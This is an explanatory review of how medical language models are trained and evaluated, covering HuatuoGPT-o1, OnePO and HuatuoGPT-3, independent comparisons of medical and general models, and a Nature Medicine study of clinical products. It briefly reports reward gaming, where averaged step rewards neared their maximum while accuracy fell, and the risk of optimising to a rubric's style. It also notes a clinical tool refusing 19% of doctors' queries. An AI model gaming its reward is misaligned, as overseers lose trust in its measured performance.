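The smaller HuatuoGPT-o1 started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its average score on seven sets of medical and biological questions rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after SFT on GPT-4o's examples, and to 63.9% after reinforcement learning. The 70-billion-parameter version went from 70.3% to 71.0% and then to 73.4%. The larger model apparently had little left to learn from GPT-4o's examples, but reinforcement learning with checked answers still helped.

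The ablations used the 8-billion-parameter model and grouped the tests into five sets. Fine-tuning on the original questions and their correct options barely changed the average score, from 58.4% to 58.2%. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's final responses without the reasoning gave 61.2%, and including the long reasoning gave 63.0%. Reinforcement learning then added 1.1 points to the model that answered directly and 3.6 points to the one that reasoned at length. Long reasoning helped more during reinforcement learning than during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because longer attempts vary more, which gives reinforcement learning a wider range to select from. With the same reward, PPO reached 66.6% and DPO 64.2%.

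The developers repeated the process in Chinese, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and using 40,000 problems from the training questions of the CMB benchmark. The average on four Chinese tests rose from 70.8% to 72.6% after SFT and then to 75.4% after reinforcement learning. The gain was smallest on CMB's own exam questions, at 2.3 points, so the model had not just learned the patterns of one question bank. Because this was a separate model trained on Chinese problems, the results show that the method works in another language, but not whether training in English would improve answers in Chinese.

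Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in an outside test, reported in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. The 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 averaged 66.5% across four datasets, compared with 63.5% for its starting model. It did better on all three sets of exam questions but worse on DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic diagnosis, where it scored 66.0% and the starting model 69.5%. The improvement carried over to new exam questions but apparently not to a different way of presenting patients.

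A reward based only on the final answer also doesn't assess the model's reasoning. Fan and colleagues instead had a second medical model score every step of the reasoning, and used the lowest score as the reward. They trained Llama 3.1 this way on MedQA questions, without using the correct answers, and its accuracy on DDXPlus rose from 65.7% to 72.3%. Elsewhere they report a baseline of 69.5% for the same model, which would reduce the gain from 6.6 points to 2.8. When they used the average step score instead of the lowest, the reward rose almost to its maximum but accuracy on MedQA fell below its starting level, because many easy steps could offset a bad one.

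### Why reinforcement learning misses unfamiliar words

HuatuoGPT-o1 needed SFT because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and an untrained model rarely produces good ones. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid SFT in HuatuoGPT-3, arguing that imitation narrows the range of answers a model later tries. Their method, one-stage policy optimisation (OnePO), puts an answer from a stronger "teacher" model into the group of eight answers that GRPO compares.

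Adding the teacher's answer does not work well, because the model might almost never write that answer's most useful words itself. GRPO's clipping rule limits the ratio of a token's current probability to its earlier probability, here to 1.28. A probability of 0.001 can therefore rise only to 0.00128 in one round, and would need about 19 rounds to reach 0.1.

Some methods get around the limit by dividing by a constant, such as 1. The limit then no longer gets in the way, but the training signal becomes very weak. For a token with probability π, the updates are proportional to

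SFT: ∇ log π

Reinforcement learning on a teacher's answer: A · π · ∇ log π

Here ∇ log π is the change to the model's parameters that raises the token's log-probability fastest, and A is the answer's advantage. The important difference from SFT is the extra factor π, the token's probability. If A is 1, a token with probability 0.001 gets a thousandth of the SFT signal, and one with probability 0.9 gets nine tenths. Training therefore mostly reinforces words the model was already likely to produce, and does very little to teach it the name of an unfamiliar drug. Chen and colleagues call this "gradient starvation".

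*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) had already described the problem and addressed it by giving unlikely tokens more weight. The medical comparisons for OnePO do not include that method, so they do not show which of the two works better.

### A probability floor and a retiring teacher

OnePO's first remedy changes the ratio for the teacher's tokens to

ratio = π / max(π_old, 0.1)

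where π_old is the token's probability at the start of the round. With this floor of 0.1, the token of probability 0.001 starts with a ratio of 0.01 and can rise to 0.128 before it reaches the limit. The signal is still only a hundredth of SFT's, so OnePO also multiplies it by 0.1/π. In this case that is 100, which restores the full strength. Once the token's probability reaches 0.1, both corrections switch off and ordinary GRPO takes over.

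In the experiment with the invented drug AHA-Medicine, the tokens in the drug's name started with a typical probability of about 0.001. By the eighth training step, this had risen to 0.99 with OnePO, but only to 0.0013 without the rescaling. The OnePO model later recognised that the drug was fictitious, unlike the model that had started with SFT. This is good evidence that the rescaling speeds up learning of unfamiliar words, but not that OnePO protects against a teacher's mistakes in general.

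The second remedy keeps the model from imitating teacher answers worse than those it can already produce. Suppose the model's answers to a request score 0.5 on average and 0.7 at best, and the teacher's answer scores 0.6. GRPO would push the model towards the teacher's answer because it is above average, even though the model's best answer is better. OnePO keeps the teacher's answer only if it scores higher than all eight of the model's own, in which case it replaces one of them. On an exam question, this means the teacher's answer must be right and all eight of the model's must be wrong. As the model improved, the share of teacher answers discarded approached 100%.

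### Three routes from the same base model

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, a general base model with 8 billion parameters, using 20,000 training tasks. Half were difficult multiple-choice questions with verifiable rewards. The other half were open-ended tasks with rubrics, which GPT-5 Chat wrote from published case reports. In one, the model must write a referral letter for a woman with a bulging artery in her arm. It earns points for explaining why her poor kidney function rules out a scan with contrast dye, and loses points for inventing medical history.

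The table shows scores in percent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. Medbullets and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice tests, and MedXpertQA is harder.

| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| SFT alone | 36.8 | 2.4 | 56.6 | 17.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 59.8 | 25.2 | 48.1 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 22.5 |
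| OnePO | 67.2 | 44.5 | 65.2 | 25.9 |

Both methods that combined a teacher with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone on every test, and by more than 15 points on Medbullets and HealthBench Hard.

OnePO's lead over the usual two stages is much smaller. It was 2.7 points on HealthBench, and 1.8 points when GPT-5 Chat was the teacher. On HealthBench Professional it was 1.3 points (37.1 against 35.8), which could easily be chance on 525 tasks. OnePO scored higher on all six medical tests with both teachers, so a real advantage is likely. But Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary between runs.

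The two-stage model may also have had a weak first stage. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) re-examined similar claims in mathematics and found that a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had caused SFT to ignore much of its data in several studies. After they fixed this bug and a smaller one, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 3.8 points higher with a Qwen model and 22.2 points higher with Llama than the best method that mixed in teacher answers.

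Limozin and colleagues did not test OnePO, and nothing suggests that the bug affected it. They also traced one weak SFT result to poor settings, including a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Chen and colleagues write that their three routes shared the same hyperparameters, and their reinforcement learning used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If SFT ran at that rate, the model may have learned too little from it. The best rate differs between models, so a few SFT runs at higher rates would be needed to settle this.

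The choice of teacher made little difference. OnePO scored 66.0 on HealthBench with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, 67.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 65.4 with GPT-5 Chat. Qwen3-8B is the same size as the student and scored only 45.9 itself. Since the student finished 20 points ahead of Qwen3-8B, it must have learned most of what HealthBench measures from the rewards, and the teacher seems mainly to have got the training started.

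### When a teacher does more harm than good

The ablations used GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, and the full method scored 65.4 on HealthBench. The score fell to 57.3 without the rescaling and to 52.7 without retirement, which is close to GPT-5 Chat's own 51.9. Setting the floor to zero gave the lowest score, 49.1, probably because this also switches off the rescaling, which applies only to tokens below the floor.

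All three results are lower than the 59.8 that the model reached without a teacher, probably because a strong teacher answer raises the group's average, so more of the model's own answers count as failures. If the model also cannot learn from the teacher's answer, it does worse than if it had trained without a teacher.

The HealthBench score also depended on the size of the floor. It was 58.3 with a floor of 0.01, 64.8 with 0.05, 62.1 with 0.2 and 60.2 with 0.5. A low floor gives unfamiliar words too little help, while a high one keeps pulling the model towards the teacher's wording. The differences between nearby settings are about as large as OnePO's lead over the two-stage method, so a slightly worse floor could erase that lead.

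### Exam rewards and rubric rewards

To see what each kind of reward contributed, Chen and colleagues trained the same model on only the exam questions or only the rubric tasks, again with GPT-5 Chat as the teacher.

| Training tasks | HealthBench | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro, medical part | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
| 10,000 exam questions | 24.2 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 24.8 |
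| 10,000 rubric tasks | 63.7 | 44.8 | 67.0 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 24.9 |

Each kind of training mainly improved scores on the tests it resembled. Training on exam questions more than doubled the scores on Medbullets and MedXpertQA but raised HealthBench by only 2.1 points. Training on rubric tasks nearly tripled the HealthBench score but barely changed the MedXpertQA score. It also improved scores on the easier exams, perhaps because the base model had trouble putting answers in the required format and any training helped with that.

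The model may have learned something useful to patients from exam training despite its low HealthBench score. The exam tasks required only the letter of the correct option, so training did not reward full replies, and a rubric gives no credit for knowledge that the reply leaves out. Still, developers would greatly overestimate this model's usefulness if they tested it only on exams, and would overestimate the rubric-trained model's medical knowledge if they tested it only on HealthBench.

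The combined model nearly matched or slightly exceeded the better of the two specialised models on every test. It also trained on twice as many tasks, so its small lead on HealthBench may come from the extra training.

### The 27B model against its starting model

The team trained the released HuatuoGPT-3 models on 30,000 exam questions and 40,000 rubric tasks, 10,000 of which came from outside medicine. The models start from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B. The table compares the larger HuatuoGPT-3 model with its starting model and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

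| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | HuatuoGPT-3-27B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 33.3 | 71.4 | 62.5 |
| HealthBench | 55.5 | 70.1 | 57.8 |
| HealthBench Hard | 30.6 | 49.4 | 32.1 |
| Medbullets | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 84.8 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.8 | 48.1 | 64.4 |

HuatuoGPT-3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on all three HealthBench tests but 16.3 points lower on MedXpertQA. Training closed 57% of the gap between the starting model's score and a perfect score on HealthBench Professional, but only 12% on MedXpertQA.

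Most of the gain is probably in how the model composes an answer, including which points it covers, which warnings it gives and how well the answer fits the request. Difficult diagnoses also require knowledge and reasoning, which improved much less. Better composition may be very useful to a clinician who wants a clear referral letter, but a clinician with a puzzling patient would probably be better served by GPT-6 Astra.

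Earlier versions of HuatuoGPT-3 support this reading. *OnePO* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presented a 32-billion-parameter version that scored 70.3 on HealthBench but only 28.7 on MedXpertQA. It started from the older Qwen3-32B, according to its model card (FreedomIntelligence, *HuatuoGPT-3-32B*). The October model scored almost the same on HealthBench but nearly 20 points higher on MedXpertQA. Even without any medical training, its starting model scored 40.8 on MedXpertQA, 12 points above the earlier medical model. The MedXpertQA score seems to depend mostly on the starting model, while the training brings very different models to about 70 on HealthBench.

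The jump on HealthBench Professional is harder to explain. The 8-billion-parameter OnePO model and HuatuoGPT-3-9B both score 67.2 on HealthBench, but on HealthBench Professional they score 37.1 and 68.3. Answer length could account for some of this 31-point difference, since only HealthBench Professional penalises long answers, but it could account for all of it only if the smaller model's answers were over 10,000 characters longer on average. The starting models also differ, and the larger training set has more detailed rubrics and more varied tasks. Chen and colleagues report neither answer lengths nor a check for overlap between the added tasks and the test.

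### How closely the test resembles the training

HealthBench has its own conversations and rubrics, so a high score does not come from memorising answers, but the training did prepare the model for this kind of test. The prompt that GPT-5 Chat used to write training tasks included a sample conversation and rubric in HealthBench's format. The training program also scored answers by HealthBench's rules, using an 8-billion-parameter grader that the team had trained to reproduce the judgements of GPT-4.1, HealthBench's official judge.

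The sample rubric, for a question about a skin ulcer after a trip to the tropics, contains what looks like a mistake. One criterion deducts 8 points if the answer mentions that confirming the diagnosis is crucial. Such mistakes do not seem widespread. Language models filtered out 11.6% of the generated criteria, and a senior medical student who checked 130 of the remaining rubrics found fault with four.

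The graders agreed reasonably well with a doctor. On 200 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion, kappa was 0.62 for the training grader and 0.72 for GPT-4.1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 Chat regrade the HealthBench answers of Qwen3-8B and the OnePO model. OnePO led by 23.3 points, compared with 21.3 under GPT-4.1, so its lead did not depend on using GPT-4.1 as the grader.

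But all the graders applied the same criteria, so the main objection to rubric training remains unanswered. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested a different rubric-trained model, their judges preferred its answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers when they didn't. Chen and colleagues did not run that comparison, and no doctor compared complete answers from HuatuoGPT-3 with those of another model. Without such tests, its lead over GPT-6 Astra shows that it is better at satisfying this style of rubric. Its answers are probably somewhat better too, but by an unknown amount.

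The exams provide more independent evidence because no language model judges the answers. The training questions came from MedQA and MedMCQA, but scores on MedXpertQA also rose, by 7.3 points for the 27B model and 10.1 for the 9B model. This shows that the training carried over to harder questions from another source, although these were also multiple-choice.

Chen and colleagues also tried OnePO on writing and law, where it beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning by 1.2 to 3.4 points. They trained a new model for each field, so the results suggest that other developers could use the method in other fields, but do not show how a medically trained model handles a legal question.

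### What happened to general abilities

The 8-billion-parameter models were tested on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, for example about length or format, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 55.3 | 91.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 37.7 | 87.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 89.7 |
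| OnePO | 54.2 | 92.3 |

Chen and colleagues present these figures as evidence that OnePO preserves general abilities. But they do not give the untrained base model's scores, so the table cannot show whether any method preserved, improved or damaged those abilities. OnePO did better than the other two methods that used reinforcement learning. On IFEval, it scored about the same as SFT alone, since a difference of 1.1 points is too small to matter on a test with around 540 prompts.

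Reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the IFEval score by 6.5 points. A plausible reason is that training rewarded medical content and correct options, and only occasionally rewarded following an instruction about form, such as the required opening sentence of the referral letter. A model rewarded for covering one more symptom may well cover it even when the user has asked for two sentences.

A score of 54.2 is also low for a model meant to take instructions. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives IFEval scores of 83.0 to 85.0 for the chat model that Qwen's developers trained from the same base. The test settings may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 30 points. Qwen's chat model also had far more general training, and twenty thousand medical tasks evidently do not replace general instruction training.

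The 9B and 27B models would give a better test of what medical training does to existing abilities, because their starting models could already answer questions well. The training also had no KL penalty. But Chen and colleagues report no IFEval or GSM8K scores for either model or its starting model.

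## Medical models against general models on unfamiliar tests

A medical model can outperform its base model and still be a worse choice than the best general model. HuatuoGPT-3's gain over Qwen3.8-27B shows the effect of its medical training, while its lead over GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench is relevant to which model a clinician should use. Developers usually choose the tests for both kinds of comparison, often ones that resemble their training data. Several independent groups have repeated these comparisons on tests they chose themselves.

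### Each model against its own base

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical models, each with the general model it came from, on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the medical models had been further pretrained on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

The researchers took unusual care over the prompts, because a language model's accuracy can change with small details of layout, and the layout that suits one model rarely suits another. For each model, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 question formats and 10 sets of three worked examples on practice questions, then used the best combination in the test.

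They also counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant. To check this, they drew a new sample from the test questions 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and calculated the accuracy gap each time. If the middle 95% of these gaps included zero, they counted the result as a tie.

On average, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without worked examples, but its absolute scores were low.

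A less careful comparison would have favored the medical models. Without worked examples, they significantly outperformed their base models in 9.4% of cases. That figure rose to 70.5% when the researchers tuned the prompt for the medical model alone, gave the same prompt to its base and compared raw accuracy. Comparing raw accuracy removes ties, which explains some of the increase, since two equally good models would each win about half the time. But that alone would not raise the figure to 70.5%, so using prompts tuned for the medical models must have put the base models at a disadvantage.

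An extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), added three medical models and eight tests based on clinical notes. It covered seven families of medical language model. The developers of four of these families had compared their model with its base model, but none had tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

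| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The second row differs slightly from the earlier figures because it counts individual comparisons instead of averaging over models. The last row includes only 30 comparisons because many notes were too long to fit alongside examples.

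Medical training apparently made some models worse at stating a clear choice, even when they knew as much as their base models, and this probably explains many of the losses on knowledge questions. When the researchers restricted the models to an answer letter, the share of losses fell to 14.6% in both settings.

Two medical models stood out on the clinical notes. Without worked examples, Med42-v1-70B won 75.0% of its comparisons and Clinical-Camel-70B won 87.5%, and neither lost any. Their developers had trained them partly on conversations and question-answer pairs. Their shared base, Llama-2-70B, had no instruction tuning, so some of the gain may come simply from learning to follow instructions, which a general chat model also learns.

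Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned the medical and general models in each pair on training questions from the tests. Starting from the medical model raised accuracy on knowledge questions by 1.6% on average but did not consistently improve it on clinical notes.

These results are strong evidence that further pretraining on public medical text added little to the models of 2024. They are weaker evidence about preference training, because every question had a fixed answer. Preference training could leave a model's score on such questions unchanged and still help it explain a diagnosis more clearly or notice a missing warning.

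### Cases outside the training data

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, looked for tests that medical models were unlikely to have seen in training and chose 347 case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). Each cell in the table gives the medical model's accuracy first and the general model's second.

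| Medical model | General model | NEJM cases | JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.0%, 64.3% | 17.9%, 57.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 74.1%, 74.6% | 66.4%, 65.0% |
| Med42-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | 56.5%, 43.5% | 52.9%, 45.7% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 37.2%, 46.4% | 27.9%, 52.1% |

The 34-point gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models partly reflects the instruction training that Meta gave the general model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B was built on the plain Llama-3-8B, which did not have that training. OpenBioLLM-8B also lost to the plain version in 7 of 13 knowledge tests without worked examples and won none, so its medical training evidently did not help.

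BioMistral-7B is an even better example of the problem. Its developers trained it from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and it beat that version on 6 of 13 knowledge tests with worked examples and lost on none. Dorfner and colleagues compared it with version 0.2, which beat it on both sets of cases. Differences between the tests may explain part of the reversal, but it is quite possible that medical training improved version 0.1 and that version 0.2 was better still.

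OpenBioLLM-70B allows a cleaner comparison because it was built on the Llama model it was compared with. The two scored almost the same on the journal cases. But when a long patient record did not contain the answer to a question, Llama recognised this 91.7% of the time and OpenBioLLM-70B only 62.9%. Failing to recognise this can lead a medical assistant to invent an entry in a patient's record, which is a worse fault than missing an exam question.

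### What newer models gain

The general models in these studies are now old, and results from 2026 are more mixed. *MeditronFO* fine-tuned six general models on the same medical material. The average score on four exam collections rose by 5.3 points for Apertus-70B, 4.9 for OLMo-2-32B and 3.3 for Apertus-8B, but barely changed for Gemma-3-27B and two EuroLLM models. Four of the six models improved on HealthBench even after an adjustment for longer answers. But four models lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions.

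Gemma may have gained little on the exams because it already knew most of the material. Even so, Google's own medical version of Gemma, MedGemma, outperforms it on some tests. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared the 4-billion-parameter versions of both models, compressed to run on local hardware. Each model answered 1,273 American licensing questions three times with the same prompt. MedGemma got 53.3% right, 6.8 percentage points more than Gemma.

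Another way to supply medical knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Buskila tried this with explanations from a different exam collection and found no significant gain for either model. MedGemma's score fell by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

*MedMeta* (2026) reported a different finding about retrieval. In its test, a model writes the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. When the models relied on memory, language-model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's. When both models received source material, neither human experts nor language-model judges found a significant difference.

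The two results are compatible because the retrieved text was so different. Studies on the topic contain most of what a conclusion needs, while an explanation written for another exam question may not help. Together, the results suggest that medical training mainly helps a model recall facts, and that it matters less when a doctor can give the model the right documents.

Medical training also seems to add little if a developer plans to fine-tune the model for a particular task. *DocTalk* (2026) fine-tuned six models on the same medical questions and answers, then measured how well the medical terms in each model's answers matched those in reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The medical Llama-3-Med42-8B improved by 0.28 and the general Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.26. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the results don't show how well the models would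 handle a different task.

Some medical training makes models worse at medical tasks. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical model built on Llama 3.1, with its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. UltraMedical did worse on both and was more overconfident about specialist terms. An analysis of the models' internal components suggests that UltraMedical still had the knowledge but gave too much weight to components that respond to jargon.

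### The *Nature Medicine* study

Doctors are more likely to choose between a general chatbot and a product sold for clinical use than between Gemma and MedGemma. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three leading general models.

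The study used 500 licensing-style questions from MedQA, 500 tasks from HealthBench, and 100 anonymised queries that doctors had sent to a GPT model at NYU Langone during their daily work. Twelve doctors rated the answers to the 100 queries from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written each answer. Dennstädt gives the scores in *Medicine*, an article for the news site heise.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' queries |
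|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summaries | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models did better in all three parts, although Claude led OpenEvidence on MedQA by only three questions. Google's search summaries did about as well as the two clinical products on the doctors' queries. The doctors found no significant difference in safety, but they commented on safety-relevant omissions especially often for OpenEvidence and Google.

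The exam and HealthBench results are the easiest to dispute. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, cautions that general models may have seen the public test questions during training and that a panel of three AI models judged the answers. The panel's scores may also be too high, since GPT-5.2's 88.0 on HealthBench is far above the 63.3 that Baichuan measured for it. The panel's HealthBench scores are therefore best compared only with one another.

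The third part largely avoids both problems, since the queries came from hospital use and doctors judged the answers. Two outside experts told Spichak they found it the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that fluent, conversational answers give general models an advantage in such ratings. The choice of queries may also have helped the general models, because doctors had sent these questions to a GPT model and may take different ones to a reference work.

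OpenEvidence demanded that the study be retracted. It objected to the public tests and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had earlier asked for access to its software for their own tool. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules require. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed general models, but the company helped develop and carry out the preprint's data collection and paid the doctors who rated the answers.

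### Fine-tuned models or search tools?

The study would be evidence against extra medical training if the two clinical products were general models that had received it. If they were instead search tools built around a general model, the results would be better evidence about their search and instructions.

UpToDate Expert AI is a search tool. Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues describe it for its maker, Wolters Kluwer, in *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*. The tool retrieves passages from UpToDate, a medical reference work for doctors, and is instructed to use only that content. Another Wolters Kluwer document mentions several language models and more than 30 software agents. Neither document mentions medical fine-tuning, but it may still have been used.

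The product is designed to decline to answer if it finds nothing relevant in UpToDate, which explains why it refused 19% of the doctors' queries, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. A refusal leaves the doctor without help, but it may be preferable to an unsourced answer. Frequent refusals could also have lowered the product's average rating, depending on how the doctors scored them.

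OpenEvidence is harder to classify. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, call it a retrieval-augmented tool, whereas Spichak describes it as a language model trained on medical literature. Both could be true. OpenEvidence researchers contributed to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, which found that fairly small models built for clinical text could beat larger general ones. The company's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare, in *JPM26*, that it was training a model for cancer care. This interest in specialised models does not show which model answered the study's questions.

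TechTarget reports in *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* that neither company discloses its product's architecture, base model or training. The study cannot show whether medical fine-tuning helps, because nobody outside the companies, including the study's researchers, can compare the products with their own base models. For software buyers, it does support the conclusion that a clinical label does not guarantee better answers.

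Both companies report better results from their own tests. Dardas and colleagues scored answers to 1,669 queries against rubrics written by UpToDate's editors, and two general models had omission rates 15% higher than their product's. Those rubrics measure how closely an answer matches what the editors consider important, which favours a tool that reads from UpToDate.

In September 2026, OpenEvidence reported that its new model, Darwin, had beaten three general models on four benchmarks. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, a difference of two questions. MedQA can no longer distinguish the best medical models from the best general ones, so any advantage has to be demonstrated on harder tests or in conversation.

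### From exam questions to dialogues

The HuatuoGPT-3 experiments showed that training on exam questions did little to improve open-ended answers. In *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues asked whether models would learn more from the same medical material if it were written as a conversation.

Researchers took 10,200 exam questions and 12,000 PubMed articles and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each as a dialogue between a doctor and a patient. In one example, an exam question about a pregnant woman with a urinary infection becomes a conversation in which she gradually describes her symptoms. The doctor then reports the examination findings and names nitrofurantoin as the treatment. They trained two general 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, to write the doctor's turns. For comparison, they trained other copies on the original questions or articles.

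The test, MuddyMaze, measures how well a model ranks evidence. The model receives a patient's background, a question, the correct answer and a pool of sentences, some of which support the answer while others come from unrelated cases. It has to select the supporting sentences and put them in the right order. The main score counts a sentence only if it is in the right position. If the correct order is A, B, C, D and the model answers A, C, B, D, it scores 50%. If it puts an irrelevant sentence before A, B, C, D, it scores zero.

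Dialogue training beat exam training by 16.1% when the models ranked all the sentences at once, and by 4.1% when they chose one sentence at a time over several rounds. The table gives the main score for the single-round test, averaged over both models and three levels of difficulty.

| Training material | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0% |
| Exam questions | 14.6% |
| Exam questions as dialogues | 31.1% |
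| Articles | 30.0% |
| Articles as dialogues | 31.9% |
| Questions and articles together | 22.0% |
| Both as dialogues | 32.7% |

Training on exam questions lowered the score by about 10 points, while training on dialogues made from the same questions raised it by about 6. Most of the reported advantage therefore comes from the harm done by exam training. The original articles worked nearly as well as the dialogues based on them, which suggests that the models benefited mainly from learning to write connected medical text and only a little from the conversational form.

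A high learning rate, which makes each update larger, may have worsened the harm. Qwen's rate was 25 times as high when it was trained on exam questions alone as when it was trained on both questions and articles. Exam questions still seem to have done harm at the lower rate, since the models trained on both also scored below those without this training.

Liu and colleagues also used three standard sets of medical questions to test the models trained on each kind of material. The models trained on the dialogue versions were at least as accurate as those trained on the originals. Developers can therefore teach a model to organise evidence without lowering its exam performance, at least with models this small.

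The test still differs considerably from a consultation, because the model is given the correct answer from the start and picks from sentences that someone else has collected. The dialogues share a weakness with HuatuoGPT's distilled conversations, because Gemini also had the diagnosis when it wrote the doctor's questions.

### Other specialties, languages and guidelines

Fine-tuning that works in one specialty may not work in another, even with similar methods. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) describes two models for use in African countries, each fine-tuned for one field. The maternal health model scored 4.27 overall, up from 4.07 for its base model. The vaccination model scored 4.03, below its base model's 4.25, although clinicians preferred the two about equally.

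The researchers cite data quality as one explanation. Clinicians curated about 32% of the maternal health examples. For vaccination, about 89% of the examples came from web pages that a language model expanded, and experts wrote none of the examples. Differences in complexity between the two fields may also have contributed.

Each model answered questions only from its own field, so the study compares two attempts at specialisation but does not measure transfer between them. To measure transfer, the researchers would have to test the maternal health model and its base model on vaccination questions. If the trained model did better than its base, it would have learned something useful beyond maternal health. It would be risky for a clinic to use the trained model for every question if it did worse.

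Testing transfer between Chinese and English requires a similar design, in which a medical model and its base answer the same questions in both languages. If training in Chinese taught the model medicine, its English answers should improve too, but they might not if it mostly learned the phrasing of Chinese consultations. The HuatuoGPT-o1 team trained a separate model for each language, and Jeong's and Dorfner's groups tested only in English.

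Medical guidelines also differ between countries, and translation does not resolve those differences. For example, many African countries vaccinate babies against tuberculosis at birth, but the United States does not routinely do so. A model trained on American advice could answer fluently in the local language and still give parents the wrong schedule. To catch such errors, a test would need questions whose correct answer depends on the country, because an average score on ordinary medical questions could hide them.

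### Scale or specialisation

Zhang Chao, who founded the Chinese medical AI company Zuoshou Yisheng in 2015, argues for general models in Yicai's *每天2000多万人在豆包上“看病”，大厂们的医疗Chatbots靠什么赢？* (2026). He says their developers now buy the same high-quality medical data as specialist companies and process it in the same way. General models are also larger and learn skills from other tasks that carry over to medicine. Specialist companies mostly start from weaker open models, and in his experience further medical training often lowers performance. He expects little difference in quality on 80% to 90% of the public's health questions.

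Zhang has a commercial reason to play down medical chatbots, since his company is now looking to other services, but his argument fits the evidence on medical knowledge well. Jeong's group also pointed out that the public text used to train general models often includes PubMed papers, so training on those papers again adds little new knowledge.

Zhang still sees an opportunity for specialist developers in data that general developers cannot easily buy. When his grandfather, who was nearly 100, had appendicitis, medical chatbots listed the risks of operating and of not operating, but a human expert reviewed the case and recommended surgery. Zhang wants to train models on records that follow patients through treatment, to predict what is likely to happen after each choice. His company has begun training such a model but has not yet published results.

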